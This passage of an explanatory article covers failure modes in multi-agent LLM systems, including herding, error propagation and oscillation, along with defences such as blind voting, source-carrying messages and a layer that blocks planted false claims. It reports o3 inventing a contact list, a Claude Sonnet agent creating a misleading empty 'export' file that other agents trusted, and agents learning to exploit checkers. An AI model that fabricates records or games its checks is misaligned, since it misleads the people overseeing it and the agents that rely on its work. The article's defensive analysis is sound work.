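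That reading is impossible. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so even a group that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. The figure of 17.2 is instead a "trace-level" measure, which estimates from records of the agents' work how much extra computation their coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues define a separate task-level measure:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the group fails}}{\text{share of tasks a single agent fails}}$$

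They report that this is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below applies the definition to their average success rates.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

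Independent groups failed about 18% more often than single agents, while the other groups failed about as often as single agents. This is a real disadvantage, but much smaller than the figure of 17.2 suggests. A separate count also found 4.6% more factual errors in independent groups and an average of 22.7% fewer in the others. Letting agents check one another's work seems to have helped.

The trace-level figure is also hard to reconcile with other results in the study. Independent groups took only 58% more turns than a single agent, and the researchers recorded no coordination failures among them, since their agents exchanged no messages that could be misunderstood. It is unclear how coordination failures could have caused so much extra work in these groups.

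Trace-level amplification didn't predict performance either. Its coefficient was 0.014 ($p = 0.658$) in a regression that also included the other measures of coordination. There was some evidence that amplification did more harm on tasks that single agents already did well ($p = 0.022$), but this wasn't significant after correcting for testing 19 coefficients. The regression was unlikely to isolate the effect anyway, because Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement one amplification value and used it for every task. The measure therefore takes only five values across 260 configurations, and its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that differs between the five arrangements.

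The independent agents might also have done better if the collector had taken a majority vote instead of only joining their answers together.

### Why loose and tight don't form one scale

All these failures could be placed on one scale, with unstable groups at the loose end, herding at the tight end and a safe range in between. Kim and colleagues propose a similar scale, based on how many more turns a group takes than a single agent. They call less than 100% more turns "under-coordination", 200% to 300% the "optimal band" and more than 400% "over-coordination".

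These bands are based on only four arrangements. Independent groups fall in the lowest band, centralised and decentralised groups in the middle, and hybrid groups, with 515% extra turns, in the highest. Hybrid groups had more coordination failures than centralised ones (12.4% against 1.8%), but the two solved almost the same share of tasks, with no statistically significant difference. The middle band is better mainly because its groups achieve similar results in fewer turns.

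The best arrangement also changed with the task, which is evidence against a single safe range. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, centralised groups scored 80.8% higher than single agents and independent groups scored 57% higher. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. On command-line tasks, independent groups scored 1.7% higher than single agents, while centralised groups scored 19.2% lower.

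The guessing game shows a deeper problem with the scale, which doesn't separate how much players see from how strongly they react. The players are loosely coordinated in that they can't see one another's guesses and nobody assigns them roles. But they are tightly coupled through the error, because each player's reaction to it changes what all the others see next. If a player ignored most of the error, the group would become more stable, even though that player would have learned nothing about its partners. A designer who "loosens" a group by hiding messages may therefore leave it just as unstable.

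Agents that see everything can oscillate as well. Suppose that two reviewers estimate the cost of leaving the contract at $90,000 and $110,000, and each gives all its weight to the other. They swap estimates every round and never agree. If each moves only halfway, both reach $100,000 in one round. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give a general rule for agents that adjust their estimates in steps:

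$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \varepsilon \sum_j \bigl(x_j(t)-x_i(t)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s estimate, $\varepsilon$ is the step size, and the sum runs over the agents it hears from. If messages can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, the group is guaranteed to agree when $\varepsilon$ is less than 1 divided by the largest number of agents that any one agent hears from. Raising that number therefore calls for a smaller step, just as adding players does in the guessing game.

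Delay makes overreaction more dangerous. Suppose that players in the guessing game learn the error one round late. Their next error is then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - n\,g\,e_{t-1}$$

and it dies out only if $ng$ is below 1 instead of 2. With $ng = 1$, a group without delay would succeed in one step. With the delay, errors of 30 in the first two rounds lead to 0, −30, −30, 0 and 30, and the cycle repeats forever. People's average correction of 0.767 would still settle. The models' average of 1.386, which settles when feedback is prompt, would now produce swings that grow by about 18% a round until the limits on guesses stopped them.

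Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray analysed the same problem for connected agents in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). In their model, agents move continuously towards one another's estimates, all links run both ways, and every message takes the same time $\tau$ to arrive. The group reaches agreement only if

$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2\lambda_{\max}}$$

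where $\lambda_{\max}$ is a number that rises with the density and strength of the connections (the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix). For ten fully connected agents with links of strength 1, it is 10, so the group tolerates a delay of up to 0.16 time units. For ten agents in a ring, it is 4, and the limit is 0.39. Without any delay, however, the fully connected group would reach agreement about 26 times as fast. The links that let a group agree quickly also make it more likely to oscillate when messages arrive late.

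More links can also make a group less responsive without causing oscillation. In *Excess of Social Behavior Reduces the Capacity to Respond to Perturbations*, Mateo, Kuan and Bouffanais (2015) simulated 2,048 simple agents that followed one leader by moving towards their neighbours' average. Extra links always helped the group follow a leader that changed slowly, but always made it worse at following one that changed quickly. At intermediate speeds, a moderate number of links worked best and could roughly double the number of agents that kept up.

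This happens because each new link carries information further but also dilutes it. If one of an agent's four neighbours has noticed a change, that neighbour supplies a quarter of what the agent hears. If the agent has 40 neighbours, that neighbour supplies one fortieth, and the other 39 pull the agent towards the old state. In another simulation, a predator attacked a moving swarm. Agents with about 20 neighbours went about 40% longer between catches than agents that ignored one another, but this advantage disappeared when agents had many more neighbours.

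These simulated agents only average what they see, while a language model can recognise that one message matters more than the rest. When agents weigh messages roughly equally, the right number of links depends on how fast the facts change. Links that could help a group follow a contract through yearly amendments would stop it from keeping up with a price that changes every minute.

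## How to design for coordination without spreading mistakes

The remedies for herding, error propagation and oscillation work at different points in a task. Hiding votes helps only if agents haven't already seen them, and mistakes are easiest to correct before other agents have built on them. A designer can therefore consider the choices in the order they arise during the task.

### Before the agents talk

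The simplest protection against copying is to collect every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. An information cascade can't start then, because there are no earlier choices to follow. The agents can still talk afterwards, but the designer should keep the first answers. If the contract reviewers voted four to one for "unsafe" before the discussion and unanimously for "safe" after it, someone should ask what evidence changed the four verdicts.

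Having agents form their first answers separately duplicates work. Five agents that each read a 100-page contract read 500 pages in total, whereas five that divide it read 100. Agents also can't work separately when one step needs the output of another. For example, an agent can't estimate the cost until another has found the notice period.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, recommends this "blind voting" and suggests varying the order in which agents contribute. It gives no measured effect for either step, but there is good indirect evidence for blind voting. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, five agents that voted without debating did better on average than five that debated first.

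Running totals need the same care as votes, because visible counts helped early leads last in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues. Hiding the totals removes a useful guide to what others have done, but a shared board can keep most of that guidance by showing which clauses someone has opened, but not how many agents marked each one as important.

Blind voting doesn't correct flaws that the agents share from the start. To address those, the designer has to vary the models, the search tools or the documents. Varying the models has only a limited effect, because different models still share many errors. Mixed groups also kept oscillating in the number-guessing game.

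Giving agents different documents brings in more information, but the decisive fact may reach only one of them, as in Anthropic's hidden-profile test. The agents should therefore share what they found, preferably word for word, before any of them states a preference. If the collected evidence fits into one agent's context, several agents can gather it and one can decide.

### While they talk

Removing links between agents reduces how many others each faulty agent reaches, but it also slows corrections. It may not be enough to keep opinions varied. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In some groups every agent read all the others, and in others each agent read only some of its peers. They also ran the same agents alone, each rereading only its own earlier replies.

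Groups ended with less varied opinions than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. The pattern of links between agents changed how often each kind of outcome occurred but did not determine which one occurred. Isolation did not fully preserve variety, because even the solo agents lost 44% of theirs on average.

Fadel and colleagues then tried three ways of changing what agents saw and how they responded. The most effective removed names from messages, merged near-duplicate arguments and told agents not to treat the number of arguments as a reason. It also asked each agent twice, with the two sides in opposite orders, and changed the agent's position only if both answers moved it the same way. The three methods preserved more variety than ordinary discussion in 65 to 84 of 108 runs, but mostly by delaying the loss for about one round. That delay is useful if the discussion ends after two rounds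 but nearly worthless if it runs for ten, so the methods make sense only with a limit on rounds. The agents ran on small models and the topics had no right answers, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy the delay would save.

Labels on messages can also sway agents without giving them any more evidence. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found that models followed a wrong consensus more often when it came from their own group, and less often when it came from another group. A neutral label such as "reviewer 3" hides the group but still lets an agent remember who has been wrong before. Even with neutral labels, agents still tend to follow the majority.

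### Limiting a central agent's influence

A central agent needs a separate limit, because its mistakes reach everyone. The "equalizer" that Liu and colleagues designed gives each agent a price, $y_j$, which starts at 1. The software divides the agent's weight in every reader's context by this price, then rescales each reader's weights so that they add up to 1. After each round it multiplies the price by all the attention the agent received:

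$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}/y_j}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}/y_k}, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j \sum_i C_{ij}$$

As before, $s_{ij}$ is reader $i$'s score for source $j$, $\beta$ is the context width and $C_{ij}$ is the resulting weight. When an agent attracts more than its share, the penalty for reading it rises, and readers give it less weight.

The lead reviewer and three followers from the cost example show the effect. Every agent, including the lead, originally gives the lead half its weight, so the lead receives a total of 2 and each follower receives two-thirds. After one update, these totals become the agents' prices, and every agent gives the lead a quarter of its weight. The lead's $12,000 error then shifts the group's estimate by $3,000 instead of $6,000. But the update has to come before the agents exchange estimates, because with the original weights they all agree on $106,000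 after one round, and no later change in weights can change that estimate.

In the hidden-clue task with 24 agents and a confidently wrong agent at the centre, the equalizer raised accuracy from 5% to 62% when contexts were narrow. Simply showing agents more messages raised it to 77%. In six-player games of Werewolf with narrow contexts, the equalizer raised accuracy from zero to 55%. With 16 players, accuracy reached only 24%, or 18% when the software updated prices once a round instead of letting them settle.

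The equalizer can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 87% without it to 48% with it in the six-player game with wide contexts. It has nothing to correct when every agent has the same number of links, because no agent dominates. So it suits systems that must keep contexts short and can't avoid a central agent. If contexts can be longer, showing agents more messages is usually better, although Llama 3.1 8B did worse with wide contexts even when no agent was misleading the group.

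Giving every agent equal influence also wastes the knowledge of an agent that is more reliable than the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that, in their mathematical model, the best weights are proportional to $1/s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the typical size of agent $i$'s error, so an agent whose errors are half as large as another's should get four times the weight. A designer has to measure each agent's reliability before using these weights.

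### Messages that carry their sources

A message that includes its source lets the next agent trace a claim and see whether three reports come from one reading of the contract. It can also stop claims from changing as agents pass them on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted through chains of five agents. Some chains passed on plain text, while others passed on a record with separate fields for the claim, its source, the evidence, its history and whether anything supported it.

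When one model did all five steps, 63% of claims kept their meaning with plain text and 97% did with the record. With five different models, the shares were 31% and 96%. These figures measure how faithfully claims were copied, not whether they were supported. The record gave the claim its own field, which agents could simply repeat, but Cao and Dou did not test which part of the record made the difference.

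An agent may also have the right information about a source and not use it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models several web pages that all repeated a claim from one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified the weak origin in 97 of 100 cases. But when it passed only a written summary to the next step, 76 of the 100 final answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict on the source to the summary cut this number to 3.

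Giving models a plain verdict worked much better than giving them the raw material behind it. The model that most often presented weak claims as established still did so for 22 of 30 after it received a full map of which page cited which. When four OpenAI models received a correct verdict instead, they made no such mistakes in 400 cases and accepted all 384 well-supported claims. A message about the contract should therefore give the page number and also say "one reviewer, main text only, appendix not checked." Some newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, presented none of the weak claims as established even without a verdict.

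Shared files need the same labels as messages. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it over four days while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The error spread even though the agents came from different companies. A label showing who made the file, and from what, would have distinguished it from a real export.

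Agents don't always keep such records complete. In the chain of five models, Mistral preserved every field in only 65% of cases, so having software pass the fields along is safer than having each model rewrite them. The full method also hasn't been tested well. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence and actions, found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain from source to final action.

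### Before they act

A final check should compare the result with evidence, which for the contract means opening the appendix. If the check only measures whether the reviewers agree, herding can make a wrong verdict pass more easily.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes agents that had enough evidence to answer correctly, and even cited it in their reasoning, but still adopted an earlier agent's wrong conclusion. It therefore makes sense for a checker to work out its own answer from the contract before it sees the verdict, although this requires a second reading. Ordinary software can do simpler checks with less computation and without being influenced by another agent's conclusion. For example, it can reject a cost estimate if the notice period differs from the figure in the clause or if the appendix field is blank.

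Someone also has to compare the final result with the original request, because every step can be right even if the result answers the wrong question. For example, a group might correctly calculate the cost of leaving a contract when the company had asked whether to sign it.

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage from mistakes that the checks miss. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend starting in simulation and gradually moving to settings where failures could do more harm. They test the group as a whole because "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

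A small first release catches common mistakes far better than rare ones. If a group gets 10% of contracts wrong, a trial on 20 contracts has an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 18% if the group gets 1% wrong. Someone also has to recognise the mistake, which may take months if it is in a notice period that nobody needs yet.

Reversing a mistake requires saved versions of the work and a record of what depends on each claim. Without that record, someone who corrects the notice period may leave in place a cost estimate based on the old one. A company can withdraw a draft recommendation but usually not a signature, so the slowest and most thorough check should come just before signing. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues reserves human review for actions that are irreversible, unusual or likely to do serious harm.

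### A protective layer, step by step

Xie and colleagues combined several of these measures in software that intercepts every message between agents. It leaves the links between agents as they are and works in four steps.

1. It splits the message into single claims. "The buyer can leave on 30 days' notice, which would cost $100,000" becomes one claim about the notice period and one about the cost.
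2. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. A claim is green if it follows from the record, red if it contradicts the record, and yellow if the record doesn't settle it.
3. It deals with the yellow claims. Depending on the setting, it either tags them as uncertain or looks up outside evidence and asks a language model to judge them. A verified claim turns green and joins the record, and a refuted one turns red.
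4. If any claim is red, it holds back the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the red claims and sends any remaining yellow ones with a warning.

The researchers planted false claims in three agent frameworks and recorded how often the finished work did not contain them. The "disguised" column averages their results for claims presented as company policy or as urgent security fixes.

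| Protection | Treatment of uncertain claims | Kept out, all claims | Kept out, disguised claims | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | None | 32% | 6% | 101 s | 13,212 |
| Layer, fast setting | Tag and pass on | 89% | 86% | 150 s | 20,789 |
| Layer, balanced setting | Verify those from influential agents | 93% | 90% | 179 s | 30,947 |
| Layer, strict setting | Verify all | 94% | 93% | 215 s | 56,314 |

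Self-review helps less than the overall figure suggests, because agents mostly ignored plainly stated false claims anyway. The fast setting provides most of the benefit. The strict setting keeps out another five percentage points of false claims but uses 2.7 times as many tokens.

Blocking false claims was essential. When Xie and colleagues let the layer detect them but not block them, it kept out only 3%, about the same as no protection, and still used 34,991 tokens per task. It kept out 14% without detection and 40% without the first step, which splits messages into claims.

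Some results were worse than the averages suggest. In LangGraph, the strict setting kept out only 45% of false security fixes in general-knowledge tasks, while the fast setting kept out 82.5%, so more verification was not always better. The researchers also built the knowledge base that the layer used, and a company may have no equally good reference for its own contracts. Their measure counts only whether the false claim reached the finished work, not whether the work was otherwise correct.

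### When a checker fails

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agents it checks. Training can make this worse, because agents trained on a checker's scores can learn to exploit its weaknesses, as Reid and colleagues warn in a 2026 report. Changing the kind of check is likely to help more than changing the model. For example, a program that runs the code misses different mistakes than a model that reads it.

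Adding a second checker has its own cost. If each one independently rejects 5% of sound work, together they reject almost 10%.

A checker that everyone relies on can also become a single point of failure. Suppose the protective layer wrongly confirms the 30-day notice period. It will then mark claims that follow from this error as green, and when a reviewer reports the 180-day clause, it will mark the correction as red and send it back. The four models in the *LaunderBench* test followed a correct verdict in all 784 cases, which suggests they might follow a wrong one just as readily. Agents therefore need a way to challenge the record, with a rule that new primary evidence reopens a confirmed claim.

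Human checkers also fail when agents send them more work than they can read. Ten agents that each request 12 approvals an hour leave one reviewer 30 seconds per decision. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load and slowing the agents when requests exceed it. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. A designer can test automated checkers the same way, and should include errors that the agents tend to make.

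### What isolation gives up

Complete isolation would prevent copying, but it would also stop agents from learning from one another. Anthropic's search for security flaws gives some idea of the loss. Cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The cooperating agents also reviewed one another's findings, and an extra agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real.

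The cooperating group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, against 3.2 for the separate agents. But the difference largely disappeared in the core directories, where the separate agents were told to look, and about half of the cooperating group's finds were elsewhere. Part of the cooperating group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere, which a designer could also give to agents that never communicate.

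Communication still helped the cooperating agents, which built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. But this larger group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so a company that can afford both searches should run both.

Sharing findings was also unusually safe in this task, because anyone can test a reported flaw against the code, and a false report wastes time without becoming part of another agent's work. By contrast, a wrong notice period can end up in a cost estimate without anyone checking it.

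### Where guidance goes further than the evidence

The two reports by Reid and colleagues are useful as checklists, but they don't show which treatments work best. The 2025 report analyses six ways groups can fail, such as cascading errors and conformity. It deliberately proposes no treatments and says that the field has no mature standards. The 2026 report adds many treatments, often without measurements of their effect.

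It ranks structured handoffs, in which agents fill in set fields instead of writing free text, among the most valuable technical measures. Its evidence mainly shows that free-text handoffs often fail, which doesn't establish that set fields would fix them. Later experiments by Cao and Dou and by Jiao and colleagues provide some evidence that they do, but only for short chains and simple claims.

The evidence for the advice on conformity is weaker. The 2026 report suggests adding a devil's advocate, condensing the discussion so that repeated answers stand out less, and asking agents to reflect. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, reflection made agents better at resisting wrong peers but worse at accepting corrections. The strongest method that Fadel and colleagues tried, which included a devil's advocate, only delayed the loss of variety. The report also recommends shortening the history that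 agents read, which could remove the one message that quotes the appendix.

Most of these remedies assume that one organisation controls every agent. A company can hide its own reviewers' votes from one another and restore an earlier draft, but it can't do either for a supplier's agent. The 2026 report treats systems that span several organisations separately and says their controls depend on shared agreements. It also acknowledges that pre-release tests differ widely from real use, and that companies rarely publish the failures they catch internally. Without those records, nobody can say how often the recommended controls prevent harm outside an experiment.

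### The same ten agents on three tasks

The right arrangement depends on what the agents are producing. Suppose a company has ten agents and three jobs for them: estimating the cost of leaving a contract, writing software that tracks its contracts, and searching 1,000 old contracts for hidden notice periods.

| | Estimate | Shared codebase | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents see | Nothing until all ten have answered, then the clauses that others quote | The current code and who is changing which part | Which contracts others have read and what they found |
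| Who decides | Software takes the middle estimate | One queue accepts changes, and each part has an owner | Each agent, within its own share of the contracts |
| Check | Open the quoted clauses | Run tests on the combined code | Have another agent read the clause behind each find |

Loose coordination suits the estimate because the group's advantage comes from agents making different errors. If each of ten agents is typically wrong by $10,000 and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about $3,200. With a correlation of 0.3, that rises to $6,100, and doubling the group to 20 agents only reduces it to $5,800. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 with ten agents, perhaps by varying their models and documents, lowers it to $4,400. Using the median instead of the average also protects against a single absurd answer. If nine agents say about $100,000 and one adds a zero,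 the average is $190,000 but the median barely moves.

Agents need tight coordination wherever their changes to the codebase can conflict. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 5% chance of making conflicting changes, the chance of a round without any conflict is about 10%. Dividing the code into five parts, with two agents on each, leaves five pairs that can easily conflict and raises that chance to 77%. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, naming one agent chief executive made little difference, so enforcing ownership in software is probably better than relying on a title. When a test fails, the queue should assign the repair to one agent, or all ten may try to fix it at once.

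This control can delay changes. If the tests take ten minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it accepts six changes an hour. If ten agents each finish one change an hour, the backlog would grow by four every hour. The company would then need faster tests, or separate queues for parts of the code that don't affect one another.

Agents should divide the contracts for the search but share what they learn. If each agent picks 100 contracts at random, the group reads only about 650 different ones. Suppose each agent spots 70% of the hidden notice periods in the contracts it reads. The group then finds about 52% of them all by picking at random, and 70% if each agent is assigned its own 100 contracts. Copies of one model might do worse than random, because they tend to make similar choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose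 one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could talk to one another.

One agent's discovery can still be useful to the whole group. If an agent finds a notice period in a pricing schedule, the others should learn that such schedules are worth opening. Two or three agents can go back through the contracts the group has already read, while the rest continue with their own. If all ten went back, nobody would be reading the remaining contracts.
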